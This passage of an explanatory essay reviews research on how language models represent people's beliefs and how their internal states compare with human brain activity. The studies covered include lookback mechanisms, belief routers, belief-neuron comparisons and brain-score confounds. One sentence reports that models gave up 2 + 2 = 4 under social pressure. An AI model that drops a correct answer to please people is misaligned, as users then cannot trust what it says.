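The model labels each character, object and place by its order in the story, so Ben, the hat and the basket all get the label "second". Alongside the basket's label, it stores copies of the labels for Ben and the hat, which together serve as an address. When the question mentions Ben and the hat, the model copies their labels again and looks back for a matching address. It finds the one stored with the basket but retrieves only the label "second place". It then looks back again, uses this label to find the word "basket",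 and gives that as its answer.

If one character can watch another, an extra signal determines whether the first character's belief includes a change the second one makes. Anne's move, for example, would affect Sally's belief only if Sally saw it.

### One place for the value, another for the point of view

Sometimes a text states what a person believes, so the model doesn't need such a search. Steele and colleagues tested whether a model represents stated and inferred beliefs in the same form. The sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue" states a belief. The model would have to infer a belief if it read that Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol should then think the cup is blue.

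Steele and colleagues looked separately at stated and inferred beliefs, searching for directions in the model's activations that they could swap between stories to change its answer. The directions they found for each kind of belief also worked for the other. In models not trained to follow instructions, the directions had 74 to 97 percent as much effect on the other kind of belief as on their own. The researchers call this shared part of the activations the value slot.

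When the model had to infer a belief, its answer depended on what the text said people could see. Changing which painter Carol had seen changed the answer about 99 percent of the time. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged at least 95 percent of the time. So the model has two ways of filling the slot that holds a person's belief, and only one involves working out what that person saw.

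The next experiment used stories in which the belief conflicts with the facts, such as the one in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. Directions trained on questions about the belief also changed answers about the cup's real colour, and vice versa, with about 85 to 95 percent of their usual effect. If the value slot were a store for beliefs, changing it should have affected answers about what Anna thinks much more than answers about the cup. A linear probe could still distinguish perfectly between colour words from the sentence about Anna and those from the sentence about reality. The activations contained that information, but not in the part that controlled the colour of the answer.

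Steele and colleagues looked for the part of the activations that selects between Anna's view and reality. They took a small part of the model's state from a second context about a different object and colour, such as one in which Ben believes a hat is green, and copied it into the end of "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red". The model instead completed it with "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be. If the copied part had contained a colour, the output should have been "green". In the main experiments this swap worked every time, as did the reverse swap, from Anna's view to reality.

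Steele and colleagues call a mechanism that makes this selection a router. There is one for belief and one for reality. Using the wrong one produced at most 28 percent of the normal effect, and usually far less. Removing a router also changed ordinary answers. In one model, removing the belief router lowered accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96 percent to 0, and removing the reality router lowered accuracy on questions about the facts from 100 percent to 2. Removing random directions had almost no effect. These results make it unlikely that the copying experiments worked only by activating a route the models don't normally use.

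The results held in models from three families with 7 to 14 billion weights, which is good evidence that the arrangement isn't specific to one model. However, the sentences were very simple, and nearly all the answers were colours. One secondary control also failed in the Qwen models. Steele and colleagues attribute this failure to the unusual contexts they had copied from. They report in a companion paper that the same arrangement handles other departures from reality, such as fiction and counterfactuals, so even the router may not be specific to belief.

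### An outdated belief and an outdated list

Sahin and colleagues compared beliefs with photographs, as neuroscientists do, and added a programming task with no people or pictures in it. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, so later changes to `a` don't affect `b`. With `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so changing `a` also changes `b`. In the first case `b` is like Sally's belief when she has left the room, and in the second it is like her belief when she stays and watches.

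The researchers wanted to know which of Qwen2.5-14B's 1,920 attention heads notice that a belief, photograph or list has diverged from the current situation, and which retrieve the answer. They built pairs of prompts that differed in only one of these respects, or in both. For each head, they copied its output from one prompt into the other and measured the effect on the model's preference between two answers:

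score = (s₁ − s₀) after copying − (s₁ − s₀) before copying

Here s₁ is the model's raw score, or logit, for the answer that the copied information should favour, and s₀ is its logit for the original answer. Adding 1 to s₁ − s₀ multiplies the odds of the favoured answer relative to the original by about 2.7.

In the belief task, the attention heads that mattered most for divergence were in layers 29 to 35, and those that mattered most for retrieval were in layers 36 to 46. Across all heads, the divergence and retrieval scores correlated at only 0.21. When both divergence and the answer changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (correlation 0.98). Gemma-2-27B, a model from another family, gave similar results.

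The divergence scores correlated much more strongly across subjects, at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.87 between beliefs and code. By this measure, the model handles an outdated belief even more like an outdated list than like an outdated photograph.

Sahin and colleagues then selected 22 heads that affected answers about beliefs through divergence and not mainly through retrieval. For each kind of task, they calculated the difference in the heads' average outputs between diverged and undiverged prompts, then added it to the heads' outputs on other prompts. On prompts about beliefs, the difference from belief tasks moved the answers by 20.9 logits more than a random direction did. The difference from photograph tasks moved them by 23.2, and the one from code tasks by 15.6. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect of the task's own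 difference.

| Source of the difference | On beliefs | On photographs | On code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Reversing the difference reversed its effect, and shuffling the difference among the heads almost eliminated the effect. The three tasks therefore share a signal that can change the model's answers. The overlap is partial, since the effect of code on photographs was only 23 percent. The researchers had chosen the 22 heads for their effect on beliefs, which may be why transfer worked best for beliefs.

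The signal seems to determine which version of the situation the retrieval heads use. When the researchers removed a direction associated with false beliefs just before the retrieval layers, the heads there attended less to the object's old location and more to its current one. Adding it to stories about true beliefs had the opposite effect. But there were only two locations, so these results can't show whether the signal means "use the older version" or simply biases the heads towards one location.

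This signal may be distinct from Steele and colleagues' routers. The routers respond to whether a question is about Anna's view or about reality, whereas Sahin and colleagues kept the question the same and varied whether Anna's view was out of date. A model could first identify whose view the question concerns, then detect whether that view is out of date, and only then look back for the answer. Sahin and colleagues suggest that their signal and the lookback may belong to one process, but nobody has yet traced the routers, the signal and the lookback in the same model on the same story.

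### Same answers, different division of labour

People and language models often give the same answers to questions about another person's beliefs, but they appear to process those questions differently. The right temporoparietal junction in people responds more to beliefs than to photographs, while the attention heads that detect an outdated belief in Qwen also detect an outdated photograph. If both findings hold up, answering these questions doesn't require mechanisms specialised for reasoning about minds.

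The comparison is uneven, though, because imaging studies measure how active a region is, while Sahin and colleagues measured how much each head affects the answer. A head could be more active for beliefs than for photographs and still matter equally for both. Subtracting activity for photographs from activity for beliefs also hides anything the two share, while correlating the scores of all 1,920 heads gives little weight to a few heads that matter only for beliefs. Igelström and colleagues did find activity common to several tasks when they looked for it in people.

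Sahin and colleagues say that the model may have further steps that are specific to belief. With a correlation of 0.76, the scores for photographs account for only about 58 percent of the variation in the scores for beliefs. Some of the rest is noise, but some could come from specialised heads. Their stories also came from just three templates, in which the outdated location was always mentioned first, so the model might have used a shortcut that would fail on richer stories. The code task, where they could vary the position of the answer, makes such a shortcut less likely. Other models may also differ. Researchers applied to language models a neuroscience method for locating specialised brain regions, and found specialised social units in some models, with large differences between models.

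Brains and language models also show some suggestive similarities. The right junction seems to carry what someone believes without marking it as true or false, much as the value slot holds "blue" without marking it as Anna's belief. In Kolling and colleagues' experiment, dorsomedial activity changed with whose view people had to report, which is roughly what the routers do. But Kolling and colleagues also found a region that tracked the real situation whichever question people answered, while Steele and colleagues found one slot that served both questions. The similarities are between very general descriptions, and any system that answers questions about two points of view needs a way to choose between them.

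A stronger test would give people and models the same stories about beliefs, photographs and lists, and check whether the models' internal states predict brain activity beyond what simpler explanations predict. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Both visual and theory-of-mind computations explain unique variance in the social brain*, found that visual and theory-of-mind computations each explain some activity in social brain regions that the other doesn't, so matching activity there wouldn't be enough to show that a model represents beliefs as people do.

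### Are there belief neurons in language models?

Jamali and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far. They gave models with up to 40 billion weights 76 trials adapted from the stories their patients had heard. They treated each unit's activation like a neuron's firing rate and tested whether it differed between true and false beliefs. In the best layer of Falcon-40b, 6.3 percent of the units responded differently, compared with 23 percent of the human neurons. They describe this as a "striking resemblance" and suggest that both systems encode others' beliefs by a similar mechanism.

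The percentages are hard to interpret because the test counted any unit with a p-value below 0.05, a threshold that about 5 percent of unrelated units should pass by chance. Of the 212 neurons, 49 passed, far more than the 11 or so expected by chance. But the 6.3 percent of model units that passed is barely above chance, especially for the best of many layers. The average for models with at least 12 billion weights was even lower, at 3.9 percent.

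However, fewer units than that may have passed by chance. Each pair of stories used similar words and ended with the same question, so a unit's activations may have varied more between pairs than within them. In that case, a test that ignores the pairing is too strict. Only 0.6 percent of units passed in smaller models, and shuffling the words of the stories significantly lowered the percentage in the large models. The large models therefore probably represented some difference between the stories, but the 6.3 and 23 percent can't be treated as measures of the same thing.

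A difference between true-belief and false-belief stories also needn't be about belief. In one pair, Charles's wallet either falls on the floor after he leaves or stays where it was, so a unit that registers whether something moved would pass the test. More generally, a unit could pass by detecting divergence, which Sahin and colleagues also found in photographs and code. The recordings from patients included physical representations as a control, but the analysis of the models did not, so it could match neurons that distinguish beliefs from other representations with units that don't.

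Jamali and colleagues also did not change any of the units to see whether the answers changed. A probe on all the units in a layer could tell true-belief stories from false-belief stories about 75 percent of the time in the large models, compared with 55 percent after shuffling. But the models answered only 52 percent of the false-belief questions correctly on average, when guessing would give 50 percent, and the best model reached 69 percent. The study is evidence that larger models carry information about whether a belief matches the facts, but weak evidence that they carry it in the same way as the brain.

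### How much can text explain?

Children's skill at reasoning about beliefs is related to the language they hear, and some researchers think people learn part of this skill from language. Researchers can use language models to test whether text alone would be enough to learn it. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open models 192 short passages in which someone moves an object while its owner is either present or away. They measured whether each model assigned a higher probability to the old or the new location as the end of a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the". Earlier, 613 people had each read one of the same passages.

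Only 14 of the 41 models (34 percent) responded reliably to whether the owner had seen the move. The best models chose the right location 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for people. Larger models did better, gaining about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in weights. A separate test used larger models, mostly with around 70 billion weights. All of them were sensitive to what the owner had seen, but none was more accurate than the best of the original 41.

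Trott and colleagues then asked whether a model's preferences could account for the human answers. In simplified form, they fitted

logit P(old location) = α + βK + γL

where P is the probability that a person chooses the old location, K records whether the owner saw the move, and L is how strongly the model prefers the old location. If the patterns a model had learned from text fully explained why people respond to what the owner saw, K should add nothing once L is in the equation. For every model, it added a great deal.

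People were also more likely to choose the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", perhaps because "thinks" hints that John is wrong. Models showed the same tendency, and the size of the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Text could therefore be enough to teach people to associate "thinks" with being wrong, even if it isn't enough to teach them to keep track of what John knows.

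These results count against the idea that people's answers just reflect patterns in language that models of this size can learn. They don't rule out a larger role for text, because the models are small by current standards and accuracy was still related to size. The equation is also a demanding test, since K would improve the fit even if L were just a noisy measure of what guides people. Even a model that matched people perfectly would show only that text can be enough for a system that reads far more of it than any person does.

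Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, tested how well language models and a Bayesian model that explicitly represents speakers' beliefs predict what people infer about those beliefs. For example, someone who asks "Does Sally know that Anne moved the marble?" probably believes that Anne did. The Bayesian model predicted people's judgements better, and Pan and Bergen suggest that explicit belief representations might be necessary for such inferences. But the result supports this only if language models don't represent beliefs explicitly, which is less clear now that researchers have found a value slot and routers inside them. The language models may have had usable representations of belief but combined them with other evidence differently from people.

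## Language models and the brain's representation of meaning, and why they match

A belief has content as well as an owner. If Anna believed that a cup was cracked rather than blue, the belief would still be hers and might still be false, but she would act differently. Two systems could both distinguish Anna's belief from the facts and still represent what she believes in quite different ways.

To study how people and language models represent meaning, researchers give both the same sentences and compare the people's brain activity with the models' activations. A match would show that people and models represent a sentence's meaning in similar ways. It would not show how either comes to believe the sentence, because the experiments don't require either to judge whether it is true.

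### Predicting brain activity from a model

Most of this research builds on one comparison or argues with it. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested 43 language models against three existing sets of recordings. Some volunteers had read short passages in an fMRI scanner, others had listened to stories in one, and patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain had read sentences word by word. The researchers fitted linear encoding models to the responses to part of the text and used them to predict the responses to the rest. Each language model's brain score was

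r / c

where r is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings would allow.

The best model, GPT2-xl, scored close to 1 on both sets of reading data and 0.32 on the stories. A score of 1 means that the correlation between the model's predictions and the brain's response equals c, which was only 0.32 for the passages and 0.17 for the single sentences. A model with a perfect score on the passages therefore accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in a voxel (0.32²).

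Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction.

In later recordings, more capable models also predicted brain activity better, at least up to a point. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from the surface of the brain in ten epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. Predictions at 160 electrodes improved with the logarithm of model size and levelled off at around 7 billion weights. One family of models, ranging from 125 million to 20 billion weights, had all learned from the same text. Larger models in this family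 predicted activity at about a third of the electrodes significantly better than the smallest one did, so differences in training text can't explain the whole effect.

Language models and the brain may also process language in a similar order. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) measured when each of GPT2-xl's 48 layers best predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a language area at the front of the brain. Deeper layers best predicted later activity, with a correlation of 0.85 between depth and timing for words the model had predicted correctly. The researchers found no clear trend near the auditory cortex. They estimated the chance level by shuffling the layers, but this estimate is probably too low because neighbouring layers have similar activations and tend to peak at similar times.

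### Pictures and their captions

A language model trained only on text can even predict how the brain responds to images. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. They ran captions written by other people through a language model called MPNet, and its activations predicted responses across the higher visual areas. They could also work backwards, using a volunteer's scan to pick a fitting description from 3.1 million captions.

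Whole captions matched the scans better than lists of the objects in the scene, and better than averages of the caption's words when the model had processed each word separately. So the match depended on how the model, MPNet, combines words. But word order made little difference to how it combined them. When the researchers scrambled the words, the activations hardly changed (the correlation with the originals was 0.91), and they matched the brain about as well as before.

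Word order may not matter much for representing a photograph, because "dog", "man" and "frisbee" suggest a particular scene in any order. It matters more for beliefs. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, but a person who believes the first will look for a doctor and a person who believes the second may look for a vet. Similarly, anyone who confused "Sally thinks Anne took the marble" with "Anne thinks Sally took the marble" would fail false-belief tasks.

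### Same words, different content

James Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, designed an experiment to address this problem. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a powerful fMRI scanner. The sentences were divided into six sets of 18, and those within each set had similar words but different meanings. For example, one set included both "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

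The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the brain's language areas with several ways of representing a sentence. The simplest averages a fixed code for each word, so it treats the two sentences about the dog as identical. Another sorts the words by role first, then compares doer with doer, action with action, and so on. If "dog" and "man" have a similarity of 0.3, and the action has a weight of 3 and the other two roles have a weight of 2 each, the similarity of the two sentences is

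(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3) / 7 = 0.6

leaving aside a constant that the method adds for each shared role. A third method represents each sentence as a graph of who did what to whom. The researchers also averaged the results for five transformers.

Across all the sentences, every method matched the brain to some degree, because the words alone distinguish sentences about cameramen from sentences about psychologists. The table shows the results within the six sets, where the words helped much less. The last column compares each method with similarity ratings from about 500 other people.

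| Method | Match with the brain | Match with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word averages | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Words sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The negative figures arise because a method can rate two sentences as very similar when the brain responds to them quite differently. Transformers did better than word averages but still gave too little weight to who did what.

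Language models may still be able to tell who bit whom. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly to rate the sentence pairs, its ratings matched people's at 0.838, better than any of the methods in the table. (GPT-4 also sorted the words for the role-based method.) The lookback experiments found that a model tracks characters and objects with labels for their order in the story. Such labels could be enough for a correct answer but have little effect on the distance between two whole sentences, especially since Fodor and colleagues averaged over all the words to represent a sentence in several of the transformers. Their experiment is therefore evidence against a shared arrangement of contents, but not against shared information.

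A more serious weakness of the comparison is that people's own ratings of the sentences had almost no correlation with the brain patterns, so it is unclear how far those patterns reflect meaning as people judge it. Fodor and colleagues suggest that this is because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the volunteers in the scanner read them one at a time. The best match with the brain was only 0.070, and the graph method matched the visual cortex better than the language areas. But the role-based method kept its advantage after the researchers controlled for how similar the sentences looked. The ranking of the methods is fairly good evidence that the brain gives more weight to roles than these transformer summaries do, but none of the methods comes close to describing what the brain does.

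### A map of opinions

Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of model directly to people's beliefs in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*. They collected 197,306 votes by 40,280 users of a debating website and turned each vote into a sentence, such as "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified". They used a small language model to place each sentence in a 768-dimensional space, then trained the model further so that opinions held by the same users were closer together than opinions that weren't.

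Before this training, the model correctly identified which of two opinions went with a third in only 38 percent of new examples, which is worse than guessing. This was probably because many of the wrong answers were the opposite of the third opinion. "I agree with the following" and "I disagree with the following" have almost the same wording, so the model placed contradictory opinions close together. After training on the votes, its accuracy was 67 percent.

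Lee and colleagues placed each user at the average position of their opinions. Democrats and Republicans then formed clearly separate groups, as did Christians and atheists, although the training had used only votes and no party or religion. To predict a vote in a new debate, the researchers chose whichever side was closer to the user. How often this worked depended on

d* = (distance to the farther side − distance to the closer side) / distance to the closer side

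Users chose the closer side about half the time when d* was near 0, and nearly always when it was around 1.5. Most debates must have had a low d*, because overall accuracy was 59 percent, compared with 53 percent for always choosing the more popular side.

This shows that people's opinions on separate issues go together and that their new opinions tend to fit their old ones. It reveals little about how anyone represents an opinion. Belief in God and opposition to abortion are close together on this map because the same users hold both, and a person could hold both without the two having anything in common in that person's brain. The map also isn't evidence of what the model believes. Its groups became clear only after the researchers had trained the model on people's votes, so the model clearly inherited them from those votes.

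### Matches that have nothing to do with meaning

It is harder to tell whether the matches with brain activity are also inherited, because several causes could produce them. The least interesting is a poorly controlled test.

Suppose a volunteer reads four sentences about volcanoes, and the scanner signal happens to be high throughout. If the researchers shuffle the sentences before splitting them into training and test data, three volcano sentences may end up in the training data and the fourth in the test data. The encoding model can learn that volcanoes go with a high signal and correctly predict the response to the fourth. It has then learned when the volunteer read the sentence, which has nothing to do with how the brain represents volcanoes.

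*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* reports that such shuffling contributed to influential but spurious findings on three widely used datasets. The position of the words and the rate at which they arrived predicted the recordings about as well as trained language models did. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) had already found in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* that sentence length, position and fixed word codes largely explained the scores of trained models on one dataset. Sentence structure added only a little, and Fodor and colleagues later found results that agree with this by other means.

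In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed an early version of the work on shuffling. He agreed that the link between next-word prediction and brain scores effectively disappears from Schrimpf and colleagues' data when the test sentences come from separate stretches of text. But he noted that those datasets were small (ten, five and five people) and rather unusual, and that other researchers had found the same link in about 100 people. Most of the studies he checked had not shuffled their data. Nastase took part in some of this research, including the two podcast studies, but his point about shuffling is easy to check. Hong and colleagues, for instance, tested their predictions on separate segments of the podcast.

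### The network's design and size

Schrimpf and colleagues also tested the models before training. With random weights, GPT2-xl still reached about 51 percent of the highest possible score, while random word codes of the same size stayed below 15 percent. This seemed to show that the transformer's design is itself brain-like.

Position and word rate accounted for everything the untrained models could predict on these datasets. That would also explain why the random word codes did so badly, since a word's code is the same wherever the word occurs. A transformer receives a signal for each word's position, which survives even when the weights are random.

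Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, removed the position signals from 19 trained models and compared the models with scans of six people reading 243 sentences. Brain scores fell by as much as 0.4. The fall might mean that the match depends on word order. It might also reflect the loss of information about sentence length, one of the quantities Feghhi and colleagues had warned about, because averaging position signals over a sentence gives a result that depends on the sentence's length.

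The evidence on size is also mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies, including three that found that larger models match the brain better. In another of the studies, Lin and others compared each trained model with an untrained copy of the same size. Once they accounted for what the untrained copies could predict, larger models no longer did better, and training may even have contributed less as models grew.

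Hong and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by reducing all the models' activations to the same number of dimensions, and larger models still did better. However, the only untrained model they tested was a copy of the smallest one. It did worse than the trained version, but this doesn't show whether a large untrained model would have beaten a small untrained one. Until someone runs both controls on the same recordings, we can't say how much of the size effect comes from what larger models learn.

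### Is prediction the shared task?

If models and brains match because both predict words, better predictors should match better. They do in several datasets, but only up to a point. López-Cardona and colleagues describe work by Hosseini and others in which models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. The extra training improved the models' predictions but did little to improve their match to the brain.

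Antonello and Huth argue in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) that language models may instead fit brain data because learning to predict words teaches them generally useful features of language. The brain could need the same features for understanding or speaking, even if it were not constantly predicting the next word. Functional constraints would still explain the match, but the shared function would be broader than prediction.

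Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, separated the two ideas. They used scans of eight people listening to 200 sentences and measured each sentence's surprisal, the average over its words of

−log P(word | the words before it)

where P comes from a language model. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. Surprisal measures how hard a sentence is to process and says nothing about its content.

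In voxels that respond most to difficult sentences, surprisal predicted activity as well as the model's full activations did. Frontal language areas tended to show this pattern. Activity depended more on content in temporal areas and in voxels that responded more to either abstract or concrete sentences. One group of voxels responded to sentences about people. The areas that depend on content are the ones that matter for comparing beliefs, because a match in a frontal area may show only that the same sentences are hard for both the model and the brain. *Linguistics and human brain* reports that even surprisal calculated from counts of short word sequences predicts brain responses, so a very simple model can produce such a match.

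Lepori and colleagues found that the model's most general features predicted brain activity best, while its more specialised ones added less. We would expect this if brains and models share the broad distinctions that any user of language needs, but also if models learn the broadest features of human writing first.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether the matching states are useful. The researchers trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well on the same text. These models did worse on other language tests, especially tests of grammar and meaning, and the researchers conclude that alignment with the brain is crucial for linguistic skill. A weaker conclusion seems safer, because brain activity varies with the grammar and meaning of what people read. A model without the information that predicts this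 activity has probably lost much of its information about grammar and meaning. The experiment shows that the information behind the match is useful to the model, which a correlation could not have shown. It doesn't show that the model has to represent this information as the brain does, or where the model got it.

### The world, or what people write about it

Two systems might also match because they learn about the same world, but a language model learns about it from what people write. It may place "basket" near "box" because the objects are alike, or because people care about storing things and write about both in similar ways.

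In the study of photographs and captions, the match between the model and the brain may come from what people pay attention to rather than from the world itself. The model never saw the photographs and the volunteers never read the captions, so the scene seems to be all that they shared. But a person wrote each caption and chose what to mention. A caption might say that a man is feeding a dog and leave out the wallpaper, and a volunteer's higher visual areas might also respond more to the man and the dog than to the wallpaper.

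Vision models allow a cleaner test because they can learn without any text. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3, which learns from images without captions or labels, changing one factor at a time. They then used linear encoding models to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs.

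| What the researchers varied | Average correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Training | 0.03 before, 0.09 after |
| Size, with the same images | 0.096 with 21 million weights, 0.107 with 1.1 billion |

Training tripled the correlation, while making the model about 50 times larger raised it by only a ninth. The model quickly came to match early visual areas but needed far more training to match the prefrontal cortex.

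The researchers then trained three identical networks on 10 million images each. One learned from ordinary photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. All three became more like the brain with training, although the volunteers had presumably seen few satellite or cell images. Nobody had framed the satellite and cell images around a face or a dog, so this part of the match is unlikely to come from human choices. It probably reflects features such as edges and textures, which occur in almost any image.

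The network trained on ordinary photographs still matched best, even in the first visual area. Raugel and colleagues suggest that these photographs are closer to what human brains experience. That is plausible, but many of them came from Instagram, where people photograph what interests them. The advantage could come from those choices or from the world people live in. Because the experiment concerns vision, it also can't show whether contents like "Anne took the marble" would converge without text.

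### Why human text is so hard to exclude

The usual experiments on language models vary shared function and inheritance from human text together. A model that trains for longer gets better at its task, but it also processes more human writing. A larger model can do more and can also absorb more detail from its training text. If the match with the brain improves with training or size, both explanations fit the result.

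Parra compared the 19 language models with three transformers that had learned to fill in gaps in protein sequences, which is nearly the same task as filling in missing words. The protein models did not match the brain, which rules out the possibility that any transformer trained to fill in gaps would match people reading. But a network that has learned only about proteins can't understand an English sentence, so it would have failed whether the match between language models and brains comes from convergence or from inheritance.

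Text also contains far more about people's minds than it would need just to state facts about the world. Writers describe what characters think, explain why they were mistaken, and choose words that suit what the reader knows. A model that predicts such text well has to pick up some of the distinctions that people draw between minds. The same is true of a model trained on another language model's text, because that other model learned from people too.

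To rule out inheritance, researchers would need networks that face the same demands as people but don't learn from human data. They could place agents in a simulated world where objects move out of sight and other agents are sometimes mistaken about where things are. If the agents had to cooperate, they could develop their own signals. Human volunteers could play the same game in a scanner, with no words on the screen. A second group of agents, with the same design and amount of training, would live in a world where everyone can see everything, so they would never need to track a false belief. If the first group's activations matched the volunteers' brain activity better than the second group's did, the demand to track beliefs would be the best explanation for the difference.

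An invented language would allow a similar test for sentences. A computer could generate descriptions of an artificial world using randomly chosen rules for word order, and both networks and volunteers could learn the language from those descriptions. Unlike the volunteers, the networks would not already know a human language. If they distinguished "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" in the way the volunteers' brains do, they couldn't have learned to do so from human writing.

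A cheaper experiment would train two language models on ordinary text, but remove every passage about what people think, know or want from one model's training data. Comparing the two would show how much a model's handling of beliefs depends on explicit talk about minds. It couldn't rule out that the models inherit their representations of belief from human writing, because stories show people acting on their beliefs even when the text never mentions those beliefs.

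### Demands that models and people do not share

If shared demands make two systems alike, demands that only one of them faces should make them differ. This prediction helps distinguish the effect of shared demands from inheritance, because a model that had simply copied human representations from text would also copy the effects of human demands, to the extent that they show up in writing. The table lists some demands that people face and most language models don't, or the reverse.

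| Demand | Who faces it | Where representations should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a body | People, whose beliefs about a cup have to guide a hand | People should represent whether the cup is within reach or too hot to hold, even when the sentence doesn't mention it |
| Saving energy | People, whose brains have to run on what they eat | Brains should soon drop details that no longer matter, such as exact wording, while a transformer can keep them |
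| Lifelong memory | People, who keep revising one set of beliefs for decades | The same sentence about Anne should affect a friend and a stranger differently, while a model with fixed weights and no stored notes starts afresh each time |
| Keeping up with speech | People, who hear one word at a time and can't go back | Brains should condense a sentence as it arrives, as a recurrent network does, while a transformer can look back at every word |
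| Predicting everyone's text | Language models, which have to continue a recipe, a contract or a page of code | Models should track spelling, layout and the type of document in much more detail than brains do |

None of the studies described here set out to test these predictions, but some of their results bear on them. Lepori and colleagues found that a text-only model's features helped to predict activity in voxels that respond more strongly to concrete sentences, so a system without a body can still capture part of what people represent about physical things. Hong and colleagues found that the match with the brain levelled off at about 7 billion weights, although larger models tended to predict the podcast's words better. Those further gains may come from aspects of text that a listener doesn't need to track. But the recordings may instead have been too noisy to show any further improvement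 in the match. Estimating the highest possible score at each electrode would help to distinguish these explanations.

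## What a match would show about artificial and human minds

If the experiment with simulated agents produced good evidence of convergence, it still would not show whether the agents have beliefs, reason like people or experience anything. It would also leave open whether the agents' states mean what the volunteers' states mean, and whether researchers could use the agents to explain anything about human brains.

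### Does the machine have beliefs?

Some people object to using the word "belief" for language models. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a post by the blogger Jessica, describes a talk in which the audience protested when the speaker mentioned the models' beliefs. The speaker tried "risk representations" and then "pseudo-probability representations", but the audience objected to those too. The speaker's best reply was that human beliefs are not so clear either, since what people report depends on how researchers ask and often doesn't explain what they decide.

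One member of that audience complained that models are just patterns of activation. A functionalist would answer that human beliefs are patterns of nerve activity, and that their causes and effects make them beliefs. On this view, if states arranged in a certain way play the role of belief in people, finding the same arrangement in a machine is only evidence that it plays the same role there. The more often the arrangement occurs without the role, the weaker that evidence is. Hennig and colleagues could partly recover belief states from networks that had not yet learned to predict rewards, so a match of that kind would be weak evidence.

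Researchers can also test directly whether a state plays the role of a belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues amplified the weaker of two competing answers inside a model, and the model's preference usually moved towards it. Once an intervention has shown that a state guides a model's answers, a resemblance to the brain adds little further evidence that it does. The resemblance could still be informative about untested parts of the role, such as whether the model would combine this belief with others to reach a new conclusion. But that assumes the parts occur together in machines as they do in people, and machines may have some without the others.

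Other philosophers don't require belief to have any particular inner form. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have, for the most part, the dispositions that people associate with believing it. Someone who believes that the marble is in the basket tends to say so, look there when they want it, draw conclusions from its being there, and feel surprised if it's gone. Someone with only some of these dispositions is in between believing and not believing. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson held that a creature's beliefs are the ones an interpreter would attribute to it to make the best overall sense of what it says and does, and that a creature without language has no beliefs.

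If any of these views is right, a failure to match doesn't count against belief either. A robot might keep track of the marble as well as a child does, and talk and act accordingly, even though its internal states resembled nothing in a child's brain. Dennett would still say that the robot believes the marble is in the basket, because that assumption predicts where the robot will go. Davidson would deny that the mice in the odour experiments have beliefs, however closely their neurons followed Bayes' rule. On these views, a close match with the brain also wouldn't mean that a model had beliefs if its behaviour was too erratic to interpret. The conversations in which models gave up 2 + 2 = 4 under social pressure are more relevant to these views than any similarity score.

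The usual objection is that a system can behave correctly for the wrong reasons. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up what to say. Its behaviour would be as easy to interpret as a person's, but few people would say that it believes anything. One reply is that nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that talks as well must therefore work out its replies somehow. Its inner workings are then relevant, but they don't have to resemble a brain's.

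### When beliefs can't be separated

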